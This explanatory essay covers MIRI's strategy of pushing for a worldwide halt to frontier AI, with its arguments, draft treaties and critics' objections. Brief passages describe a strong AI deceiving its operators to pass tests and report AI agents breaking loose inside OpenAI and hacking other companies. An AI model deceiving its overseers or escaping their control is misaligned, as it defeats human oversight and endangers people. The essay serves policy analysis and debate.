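# MIRI's 2024 communications strategy: blunt public speech aimed at halting frontier AI

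## Why MIRI turned from research to public communication

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from artificial intelligence more capable than people. For most of its history it did technical research and spoke mainly to researchers. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, and in May 2024 its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, published a communications strategy. MIRI aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide by bluntly telling policymakers and the public that it expects smarter-than-human AI to kill everyone.

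Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than humans at nearly all mental work. MIRI's writers also use the term "smarter-than-human AI", and their older texts use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a machine that can learn and reason across roughly the range of subjects that people can. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The Overton window is the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed as unthinkable.

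### The basic argument

The argument MIRI wants the public to understand starts with the power of intelligence. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), MIRI's Rob Bensinger defined general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics even though evolution never selected for skill at astrophysics. He expected machines that could apply this ability to science and engineering to outperform people immediately or very soon after they arrived. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and best-known writer, used the board game Go as an example. The program AlphaZero surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games.

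Developers create a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts an enormous array of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than by writing its goals into it line by line. In 2023 Yudkowsky held that nobody could decode what went on inside those arrays. He concluded that training would most likely produce an AI that does not do what its makers want and does not care about people. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if powerful AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

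Engineers usually solve hard problems by trying, failing and trying again. Yudkowsky's central claim in *AGI Ruin* is that this method won't work for sufficiently powerful AI, because the first failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Developers can train and test a system only while its mistakes are survivable, but the good behaviour they instil must hold up when it becomes far more capable and meets options it never had in training. Some faults may not show in the weaker system at all. For example, a weak system has little to gain from deceiving its operators, while a strong one might behave well in order to pass their tests. Yudkowsky also argued that time is limited, because hardware spreads and algorithms improve, allowing groups with ever fewer resources to build dangerous systems. In his view, either the time limit or having only one try would be a terrible challenge on its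 own, and humanity faces both.

Yudkowsky thought the problem was solvable in principle, and wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future. He also set a low bar for success, saying he would accept an AI that performed some major protective task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

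MIRI infers from this that the world should stop building more powerful general AI until someone has solved alignment. The argument is simple, but it is hard to test before such systems exist. Clearer Thinking's host asked Soares why the evident helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude should not give people hope. Anyone who accepts the reasoning in *AGI Ruin* will take only limited comfort from their helpfulness, since the worst faults are supposed to appear in stronger systems. For the same reason, neither MIRI nor a sceptic can easily settle the question by observing today's models.

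### From building AI to aligning it

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, recounted this history in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which announced the new priorities in January 2024. He wrote that the founders had assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. When Yudkowsky first looked closely at what he then called the Friendly AI problem, he decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

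Between about 2006 and 2012, MIRI mostly built a community. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the later debate about MIRI took place, grew out of those posts. The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other future technologies. It took its present name in 2013, according to the history on its website, and moved to mathematical research that it called agent foundations.

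Agent foundations research studies what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason. Standard models treat an agent as separate from its environment, with fixed channels for observations and actions. This division fails for a real AI, which is part of the world it reasons about. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, treat the boundary between agent and environment as something to derive, where older models assumed it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, from the same year, describes how to reason when possibly none of one's hypotheses matches the true environment. MIRI also held workshops for outside researchers and funded groups elsewhere to run their own.

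In 2017 MIRI's leadership grew more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and it added a set of engineering-heavy projects. MIRI kept most of this work unpublished. Soares later described it, in general terms, as a search for practical foundations for AI that people could align, without using gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a system's numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI hoped to find parts of cognition that would be transparent to the people building them, so that developers could build powerful AI another way and understand how it worked.

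### The loss of hope in research

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it at the centre of their work. He could not tell whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Pace was part of the problem. Soares described alignment as a field working under a deadline, where sound research could still arrive too late to matter. Money did not seem to be the constraint, as MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year and had enough donor support to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

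MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about other people's work. They had doubted most proposals from the wider alignment field before 2020, and the failure of their own programme did not make the alternatives look better to them. Even so, the same MIRI document listed three possible futures for the organisation, all of them research plans: a home for diverse research approaches, a commitment to one entirely new approach, or a revival of the 2017 ideas in another form. After losing faith in their own programme, the leaders looked for better research, and they turned to politicians and journalists only after a second change of belief.

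The search went badly. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking only for themselves called an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" but said it had produced essentially nothing. They thought agent foundations had been a clear success in its time, with ideas that others still use. In late 2021 an anonymous participant in an online discussion asked Yudkowsky how he would redeploy alignment researchers if he could dictate their work. He first answered that he did not know. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone, only the possibility of a miracle, by which he meant that his understanding of the problem might turn out to be wrong in some way.

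*AGI Ruin* followed in June 2022, when MIRI was still far from its later position. In it, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that humanity might simply decide not to build AGI. He argued that powerful graphics chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so if the leading developers all held back, they would only delay the outcome. He allowed one exception, a complete halt to progress in both computer hardware and software across the whole Earth, but did not treat it as a serious option. Bourgon explained in the January 2024 update that the obstacles to an enforceable international agreement had looked so large that MIRI placed much more hope in a technical solution, even though the field had achieved little.

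### The events of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Some at MIRI found them more impressive than they had expected. Bourgon wrote that the launches made it more plausible that developers could reach world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. By MIRI's reasoning, this left less time for research.

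In the fall of 2023, MIRI asked its researchers how long they expected it would take to reach AGI, as defined by the forecasting site Metaculus. Most of them responded, and the majority of those said under ten years. The median was 9 years, or about 2032, while a single answer of 52 years pulled the mean up to 14.6. The respondents were a handful of people who had chosen to work on the danger from AGI, so the poll helps explain MIRI's urgency but is weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive.

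The good news was that the new models drew attention to AI. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave a long interview to Bankless, a podcast that usually covers cryptocurrency and internet finance. The hosts were not prepared for what they heard. One of them, Ryan Sean Adams, told his co-host afterwards that he had not expected answers "so frank and so dire", and that he appreciated the honesty as a patient appreciates a doctor's honesty about a terminal illness. The episode gained a lot of traction, according to the people who posted its *Full Transcript*.

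In March 2023 several public figures signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He published a reply in TIME, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, in wording that set off a dispute about the use of force. He also explained why he wrote for a general magazine. Friends had told him that when people outside the AI industry first heard of the extinction risk, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because he found the reaction saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of talking to the industry.

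Harlan Stewart of MIRI wrote in the organisation's newsletter that the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and that a reporter asked about it at a White House press briefing. In a note added two days after publication, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal and that he expected everyone to die. He made the proposal anyway, in case enough people one day decided that they did not want to die.

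Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in machine learning, soon spoke publicly about the danger. They carried more authority than he did, and Bourgon judged their statements pivotal. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public intellectuals in signing a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Politicians who raised the subject had previously risked seeming to talk about science fiction, but now they could cite the heads of the companies building the technology.

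The last piece of evidence came from the US Senate. In December 2023 Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators invited Bourgon and fifteen others to a forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Schumer opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", AI researchers' slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Senators and their staff took notes. Bourgon wrote that at the start of the year MIRI would not have predicted such interest.

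All of this shows that the subject had become respectable, but it is much weaker evidence of support for a halt. The article's page views include readers who were appalled by it as well as readers who agreed with it, and Yudkowsky heard the reactions that gave him hope second-hand, through friends. The one-sentence statement named no policy, and three of its most prominent signatories went on building frontier AI. Schumer asked his question at a meeting whose title already contained the word "doomsday". MIRI had reason to conclude that officials and the public would now listen to the argument, but it had almost no evidence yet on whether listening would lead them to act.

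### The January 2024 update

Bourgon concluded the update cautiously. He called the change in public discussion a "glimmer of hope", said that opinion would have to move further before governments changed course, and thought the situation "a little less bleak" than a year earlier. MIRI now preferred outreach to technical work, a reversal of its earlier order, because it had lost hope in technical solutions and become more hopeful about outreach.

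The January 2024 update set three objectives. The policy objective was to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands such systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands. The communications objective was to explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience, especially where raising a neglected point might make it normal for others to discuss it. The research objective was to keep investing in a range of projects, including technical alignment work and studies to support the other two objectives. Bourgon expected policy and communications to take priority over research. Stewart's newsletter more bluntly called public communication and policy change the "new top priority".

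Communications would take up much of the staff's effort, but Bourgon described it as instrumental support for the policy objective. A government will not negotiate a treaty that its own officials and voters regard as absurd, so someone first has to bring the reasons for the treaty inside the Overton window. MIRI proposed to do this by saying candidly what it believed, which it also regarded as a good default in its own right. Because MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, a status that restricts political activity, it planned to work closely with organisations that were freer to engage in advocacy.

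Bourgon wrote that policy efforts of this kind "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked even less likely to work. Even if policymakers rejected a halt now, the arguments and precedents established in the meantime might still be useful after an AI disaster that alarmed the public without ending the world.

MIRI never meant a halt to be permanent. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, because a safe version could bring unprecedented prosperity. But Yudkowsky and Soares did not expect unaided human researchers to use the extra time well. They preferred that humanity first enhance human intelligence, perhaps by simulating human brains in detail on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. Others at MIRI had more hope for present-day research.

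Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, disagreed with the new ranking in a footnote to the update. She agreed that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but she thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage over the longer term. She wanted more of that research to serve regulators, for instance by working out how safety standards could use measurements properly. She saw a greater need for solid technical arguments aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies than for philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She did not expect substantial regulation within one to three years, and thought it would be better to influence the companies and build a scientific consensus.

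Readers disputed the premise behind the ranking, and one argued on LessWrong that MIRI had given up on alignment too early. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever formed original lines of attack on the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic concepts. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades searching for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and the field advanced within a year once Einstein dropped that assumption. On this view, slow progress among a few like-minded people is weak evidence that a problem will stay unsolved, and the sensible response is to recruit people who think differently. The objection is stronger against a claim that alignment research must fail than against MIRI's narrower claim about timing, because nobody can ensure that a conceptual breakthrough comes before a deadline that may be nine years away.

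Another reader warned that if alignment appeared to advance over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, MIRI would lose credibility because it had staked its message on alignment being difficult. Someone replying from MIRI's side accepted this risk. They were not nervous about relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and said that without it they would be much less eager for governments to intervene.

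By December 2024, MIRI was stating its position more strongly. It wrote that alignment research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research (MIRI, 2024).

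## Deciding what to ask for

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI asked the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. MIRI believed that nothing less would prevent a misaligned smarter-than-human AI from eventually destroying humanity. The 2023 open letter had called for a six-month pause, but MIRI wanted the halt to last until people knew how to build such systems safely. Duleba, like Bourgon before her, wrote that never building them would be tragic.

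MIRI states its full goal from the start, and Duleba did not treat the halt as an inflated demand to be bargained down. She observed that policymakers form coalitions by giving a little in one place to gain a little in another, and she feared that this process would weaken any law meant to keep humanity alive until it no longer worked. She thought legislators would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI takes the same uncompromising approach to describing the danger.

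This refusal makes sense if restrictions provide little safety below some threshold. For example, a ban that bound only American companies would leave everyone else free to build the same system. Advocates who work inside institutions tend to see more value in partial measures, since a modest reporting rule can pass this year and a later legislature can strengthen it. Bourgon had accepted part of this argument when he wrote that early precedents might be useful after a smaller disaster. The two sides disagree mainly about whether there will be time to pass stronger laws later.

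### The off-switch

MIRI also makes a smaller request, that governments and AI companies install an "off-switch" so that they can shut everything down if they one day decide to. Duleba used the term for a set of institutions, not a physical switch. Companies and governments would plan ahead, adopt international controls on computing power strong enough to halt any dangerous AI development, and set up quick procedures for using those controls.

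The off-switch's role in MIRI's plan has grown. In January 2024 MIRI called it the best objective to pursue if there was too little political will for a moratorium. Governments could use it to stop one dangerous project or the whole field indefinitely. In May Duleba asked for it alongside the halt, as something to build while MIRI laid the groundwork for the larger demand.

A year later, the off switch became the first stage of the halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could design and enforce a halt, compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In one, governments regulate lightly, much as they do today, and in another they hold each other back by sabotage and deterrence. The team judged every scenario unacceptably risky except "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries first build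 the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI. MIRI expects an internationally coordinated halt to follow at some later point.

A government that doubts the danger can still agree to build an off-switch as a precaution. But building one requires much of the difficult work of a halt: counting chips, agreeing on inspections and deciding who gives the order. It also leaves open when a government would use it. If MIRI is right that the first critical failure will leave no survivors, waiting for proof of the danger would mean acting too late.

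Governments cannot shut down a system they have not heard about, so an off-switch would also need rules that make companies report promptly when they lose control of an AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI gave a partial public account only at the end of July. MIRI has also warned that AI agents will probably soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control, and that nobody could then simply shut them down.

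### What the time is for

A halt does not make AI safer by itself. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argued that safe development depends on three things: progress in safety, meaning the ability to reach new levels of capability safely; the ability to measure and forecast risk; and the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, but wrote for himself. In his terms, a halt is the strongest form of restraint, and it helps only if somebody uses the time to make progress in safety or to understand the risk better.

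In the online discussion of the strategy, Duleba's answer was to make people smarter through cognitive enhancement and then leave alignment to them. Soares and Yudkowsky had already preferred this route in January.

In January MIRI also gave a reason for this order. Under a halt, an official must eventually rule that it is safe to build more capable AI, and MIRI doubted that regulators could recognise when it was. Soares proposed that researchers stop trying to create a general intelligence from scratch and work on brain emulation or enhancement instead. The risks would be far lower, and an official could tell much more easily whether the work had succeeded. This work might also bring many of the near-term benefits people hope to get from an aligned AGI.

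This plan needs a long halt. Enhancing embryos, for example, would take about two decades to produce an adult researcher, although a method that worked on adults could be quicker. When MIRI announced its draft agreement in 2025, it wrote that governments should design a halt to last for decades in case the world needs that much time. People at MIRI who have more hope for current alignment research could use a shorter halt.

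### The problem of better algorithms

The most obvious way to enforce a halt is to limit computing power, because companies train frontier systems on very large numbers of specialised chips. However, developers get more out of the same chips each year by improving their algorithms. Critics argue that a cap on training runs would therefore gain little time.

Suppose that growth in computing power multiplies the effective capability of the best systems by h each year, and that better algorithms multiply it by a. Together they multiply it by h × a, so a total gain of G takes ln G / (ln h + ln a) years. If governments freeze computing power, only the algorithms still improve, and the same gain takes ln G / ln a years. If h and a are both three, for example, an 81-fold gain takes two years without the freeze and four years with it.

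Dividing the second time by the first gives the general ratio, (ln h + ln a) / ln a, in which the size of the gain cancels out. When a is at least as large as h, the ratio is at most 2, so a freeze at most doubles the wait. A freeze lengthens the wait more when computing power contributes most of the growth. With h = 4 and a = 2, for instance, the wait triples.

The calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate under a freeze, but they might not. Researchers need the same scarce chips to test new algorithms, so a freeze could slow them down. If a fell from 3 to about 1.7, the 81-fold gain would take eight years instead of four. But a cap would also put developers under strong pressure to find algorithms that need only modest hardware, and companies could shift money from chips to that search.

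In his 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky proposed a ceiling on training runs that would be lowered over the years to offset better algorithms. If algorithms triple effective capability every year, the ceiling must fall by two-thirds every year. After ten years it would be about 59,000 times lower, and regulators would eventually have to police ordinary computers. At the same rate, a single 27-fold cut to the largest training runs would set developers back only three years, after which growth would resume.

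A halt that lasts for decades therefore has to slow the algorithms too. As a approaches 1, ln a approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. Duleba's definition of the off-switch allowed for this because it covered "any dangerous AI development activity", not only large training runs. Some supporters of a pause accept the objection and conclude that even well-designed laws would gain a few decades at most, so work on enhancement or alignment has to continue in the meantime.

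### The draft agreements

The Technical Governance Team's 2025 proposals combine limits on computing power with limits on research. In an August talk on a possible treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, team member Scher (2025) proposed an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research. He modeled the plan on past arms control agreements and acknowledged that verification would be difficult, particularly when inspectors had to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

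In November the team published a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The proposed agreement is meant to stop advances in dangerous capabilities while preserving access to existing AI applications, so someone who uses a chatbot at work might notice little change on the day it took effect. The report runs to over fifty pages, and MIRI published a short informal summary in 2026.

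The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a system. This quantity is convenient because it depends on physical equipment. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second can do about 10^22 in four months of continuous work, and a thousand such chips can do about 10^25. Inspectors who know how many chips a country has, and how long they have been running, can therefore put an upper bound on the size of any training run there. But companies use the same kinds of chips to run existing systems for their customers, so Scher and colleagues would have inspectors verify how owners use the chips as well as track them.

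Research is harder to limit, because a good idea does not need a warehouse full of equipment. Scher and colleagues would legally prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence and research that makes the agreement itself harder to verify, and they would use several forms of verification to support these bans. The second category would presumably include ways of training a powerful system on many small computers that nobody tracks. In the earlier calculation, the limits on chips hold down h and the limits on research hold down a. Over several decades, the limits on research would have to provide most of the restraint, although inspectors can check them less reliably.

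Scher and colleagues thought their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it at once, but warned that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could weaken it. Delay makes the task harder because algorithms keep improving. If they triple effective capability every year, an agreement that starts two years late needs a training limit nine times lower to have the same effect. Scher and colleagues also wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. They repeated both warnings when they published the work in conference proceedings in July 2026.

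### Evasion and defection

Developers might respond to a ban by continuing their work in secret or moving it into military programmes. A large training run is difficult to hide because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity in one place. Hiding one becomes easier as algorithms improve and less equipment is needed, which is another reason for the draft's restrictions on research. Yudkowsky's TIME article would have allowed no exceptions for governments or their militaries. But military compliance would be hard to check, because armed forces don't readily open their computing facilities to foreigners. When MIRI released the draft agreement, it promised further work on evasion by countries that sign and by groups outside their reach.

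Some states might never sign, or might sign and cheat. A country that expected its rivals to keep building would have a reason to do the same, even if it would rather everyone stopped. MIRI's critics often have China in mind. MIRI has compiled a memo of statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures, last updated in October 2026, and argues that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. The memo is useful evidence that China would at least talk, but weaker evidence that it would accept a halt, because a government can favour international discussion of AI and still object to inspectors in its data centres. In his article, Yudkowsky had contemplated the use of force against states that refuse to comply.

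Fear of defection also affects companies. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended a more limited kind of pause against the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against companies pausing alone. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) described a company that stops its own frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its example does not lead others to pause. The company would not need to wait for a treaty and could define the pause to suit its own teams. But Irving acknowledged that a conditional promise is difficult to keep, because the company must decide from ambiguous evidence whether its pause is affecting its competitors. Such a pause would fall far short of MIRI's demand, but it suggests a way to test whether rivals would reciprocate before anyone negotiates a treaty.

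### The power to enforce a halt

An authority able to enforce a worldwide halt would have considerable power. It would know where the world's advanced chips were and what people did with them, and it could ban some lines of research. MIRI listed "the threat of authoritarianism enabled by the agreement" among the subjects it still had to address. Supporters can reply that the draft leaves existing AI applications available, and that a race to superintelligence might also concentrate power in very few hands, but neither point settles who would oversee the inspectors.

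Critics also object that the plan sets no agreed condition for ending the halt, and that an authority could keep extending it. The usual answer is that the international body could change the rules once developers produced credible evidence that a new system was safe. That would require officials to make the kind of judgement MIRI distrusted in January 2024, when it preferred human enhancement partly because it thought safety was hard to recognise.

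### Whether a halt would lower the risk

The objections so far concern whether governments could carry out a halt, but the researcher Matthew Barnett questioned whether the danger justified one. Commenting on MIRI's posted strategy, he put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 per cent, while he believed several people at MIRI put it above 80 per cent without a global pause. He expected AI to be very good for people now alive, so he was much more hesitant than MIRI to shut everything down.

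If a halt cut the risk by half, the risk would fall from 80 per cent to 40 on the higher estimate and from 20 per cent to 10 on Barnett's. Most people would accept a long delay to avoid a one-in-ten chance of extinction, so Barnett's estimate would not by itself rule out a halt. It would be a bigger problem for MIRI's case if a halt left the risk unchanged, because the halt would then have no benefit on either estimate.

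A halt might fail in this way if researchers learn about safety mainly by working with increasingly capable systems, because the field would stop learning when it stopped building them. MIRI argues that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to much stronger ones. Its plan for human enhancement also does not depend on building more capable AI, but it does depend on enhancement working and on the enhanced people solving alignment.

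Another possible reason is the risk of an overhang, in which chips and ideas accumulate during a halt and capability jumps when it ends, leaving people less time to adjust. Scher wrote in a post about these arguments that he was suspicious of them, and asked whether anyone had used them successfully in other fields. Others have replied that a world able to enforce a halt could also choose to restart slowly. That would require the controls to last until the restart, which nobody can guarantee over several decades.

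A different worry is that development might never resume. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argued that recent progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably become an "AI winter" in which progress came only from slow improvements in computer hardware. The author considered a future without superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. MIRI agrees that such a future would be a tragedy, but it does not think the risk is moderate. A slow restart would also suit MIRI better than a fast one, because its own plan would take a long time.

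In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thought it unlikely that humanity would take an extremely long time to resume AI development after a halt. She compared people who worry about this to a person on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, she reasoned, people probably won't forget about it. Her argument is plausible when the interest is this strong, but it is an intuition about the distant future, as is wolajacy's forecast.

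### The demand in 2026

In autumn 2026 Scher wrote a policy statement, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on behalf of MIRI. In another update from about that time, MIRI wrote that a global conversation on AI had begun, and pointed to a series of rogue AI incidents and to calls for a possible slowdown by AI chief executives and over a thousand employees. Scher began the policy statement by noting that MIRI had warned of extinction for over two decades, but that the policy world had only recently learned of the danger. He then discussed policies that others had proposed.

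Judging by MIRI's other texts from 2026, its demand has stayed the same in substance. In June, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) described MIRI's work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the risks of frontier AI and "the need for a global halt". That summer, MIRI called on its home page for a globally coordinated and collectively enforced moratorium on developing superintelligence, to begin as soon as possible and last as long as necessary.

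The wording of MIRI's demand has shifted slightly, from frontier AI in the 2024 strategy to superintelligence on the home page. The difference could matter to anyone drafting a law, because a ban on superintelligence alone would let companies keep building more capable systems that fall just short of it, and nobody knows in advance which training run will produce it. The 2025 draft agreement avoids this problem by limiting large training runs and prohibiting research that leads toward superintelligence. MIRI makes its broadest demand on its page about the organisation, where it calls for all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

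## Deciding whom to persuade

MIRI cannot order a halt, so it has to persuade people who can. In MIRI's May 2024 strategy, Duleba named policymakers and their staff as the main audience. She also wanted to reach their advisers, the general public and readers with deep technical knowledge. MIRI planned to keep most of its material introductory, except what it wrote for technical readers.

### The theory of change

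A theory of change is the series of steps by which an organisation expects its work to achieve its goal. MIRI's first step is to reach the public, advisers and policymakers with material such as a website, a book or an interview. MIRI assumes that busy officials will come across this material or receive it from somebody they trust. The plan fails at this step if the material reaches only people who already follow AI.

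Those who see the material must then understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. MIRI assumes that people without technical training can follow the argument and will believe it once they do. But some may follow it and disagree, as Barnett did, and others may come away worried about a different danger. Akash, a commenter in the online discussion of MIRI's strategy, thought many US policymakers had heard they should fear AI because of bioweapons, but no clear case about misaligned systems taking over. An official who worries only about bioweapons might restrict who can use AI, which would do little about a system that its makers cannot control.

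Voters who understand the danger must then demand action, and their representatives must be willing to act. This step fails if people believe in the danger but still vote on prices and jobs. The representatives must then pass a strong law, although Duleba herself expected ordinary bargaining to weaken most bills. Finally, the major powers must agree on a halt and enforce it for decades, and one large country that refuses could undo the work done everywhere else.

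The plan works only if all five steps succeed. If each had an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the plan would have about a 33 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, it would have about a 3 per cent chance. The chances may well be correlated, since a frightening accident could help with several steps at once. Duleba called MIRI's policy proposals "an incredible longshot".

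### Whether understanding is enough

Duleba wrote that policymakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand the danger.

Her best argument that it is necessary was her reply to a reader who said that better algorithms would make a limit on computing power ineffective. She answered that this made it more important for powerful people to understand the problem accurately, because they could then adapt the rules as circumstances changed. A legislature that had copied a limit from someone else's draft without understanding the problem would not know when to lower it.

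However, legislators often vote for laws they have not studied, because their party, their voters or their colleagues want them to. Duleba relied on this herself when she wrote that elected officials want to please their constituents. An accident or a wave of job losses could also lead to a harsh law that has little to do with MIRI's argument. Her claim is more plausible as an account of how well a law is designed and how long it lasts than of why legislators vote for it.

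Understanding is even less likely to be sufficient. The company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction kept building frontier AI. A government could do the same if it expected its rivals to continue. MIRI could answer that anyone who keeps building has not really understood, but that would make the claim true by definition and useless for prediction.

### Policymakers and their advisers

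Duleba thought that approaching policymakers alone would be expensive and probably insufficient, because some of them lack the background to check MIRI's claims or reason deeply about them. They ask advisers instead, and MIRI hoped to persuade those who think clearly and carefully about risk, particularly those with experience in national security.

One commenter argued for approaching military strategists because policymakers listened to them about nuclear war, despite a poor record of listening to technical experts. These strategists already think about weapons that could end civilisation, and they know how to get a hearing in government. Another reader agreed that they were worth approaching but doubted the nuclear comparison, because companies release capable AI models that anyone can download and modify.

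National security advisers who believe AI is as powerful as MIRI says may also conclude that their government should build it before a rival does. Another reader in the discussion of MIRI's strategy urged it to stress that a halt would bind armies and intelligence agencies, since policymakers tend to favour their own institutions. Duleba confirmed that MIRI wanted everyone, everywhere, to stop such research. MIRI is therefore asking some of these advisers to recommend that their own side give up a possible advantage, which they are unlikely to do unless they believe the winner of the race would die too.

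### AI experts and technical readers

MIRI would like to convince AI experts, but Duleba did not expect to win over a large majority of them or think it necessary. Her strategy depends on officials hearing the argument from someone whose judgement they trust, and one good adviser may be enough.

A critic in the discussion objected that nobody should close a major industry before established researchers reach some consensus. He added that in most polls researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 per cent at most. Another commenter replied that almost no public policy could meet this standard, and gave city planning, minimum wages and pandemic prevention as examples. The critic answered that few policies are so demanding, so the standard should be higher.

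MIRI does not need most experts to share its near-certainty of extinction, because many people would support drastic measures to avoid even a 5 per cent chance of it. But a minister who hears that most experts oppose a halt has an easy reason to refuse one. MIRI can probably succeed without most experts' support, as long as they do not organise against it.

MIRI wants technical readers for a different purpose. Duleba described them as its biggest advocates, the people most likely to convince others and least likely to be swayed by a charismatic campaign from the other side. She also wanted them to hold MIRI to a high standard, which she called "putting ourselves on trial".

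In the discussion, Barnett complained that MIRI relied on analogies and informal arguments that were hard to answer precisely, and that it made few predictions about what would happen before a catastrophe. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that, unfortunately, MIRI's theory and its rivals predict much the same events until it is nearly too late. He thought MIRI was more willing to make specific predictions than the average intellectual, but less willing than some others who work on AI risk. Technical readers can find errors in MIRI's reasoning, but if Kokotajlo is right, they cannot settle the main question for officials in time.

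### Public opinion and the Overton window

MIRI expects public opinion to help in two ways. As more voters call for regulation, politicians have more reason to provide it. Politicians can also consider measures that most voters do not yet support, so long as people can discuss them seriously. For example, a minister would look foolish for being the first to mention an AI treaty, but can ask officials to study one after newspapers and other politicians have raised it.

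Duleba wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, not shift it. She did not define the difference, but the rest of her strategy suggests one. A campaigner shifts the window by asking for something slightly bolder than current policy, waiting until it seems ordinary, and then asking for more. Reporting rules might lead to licences, and licences to a limit on training. Each stage could take years, and MIRI's researchers mostly expected AGI within ten years. To shatter the window, MIRI would present its whole demand to the public at once and ask people to judge it on its merits, however far it is from current policy.

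MIRI's approach gives up the trust and experience that officials gain from small measures. A hostile commenter predicted that the public would see MIRI as just another of the hundreds of groups that believe the world is about to end. He advised it to start with things people already worry about, such as jobs, copyright and impersonation. Someone else replied that most people readily see why a more capable species would be dangerous, and that adding other complaints would make the message less clear.

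An example from the same discussion suggests that a proposal can become politically acceptable without the argument for it being accepted. A member of a United Nations advisory body on AI said that its interim report recommended "off-switches" but otherwise assumed that AI would not be a big deal any time soon. MIRI would welcome the recommendation, but by its reasoning, officials who do not expect powerful AI soon are unlikely to build an off-switch strong enough to matter.

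### Reaching busy officials

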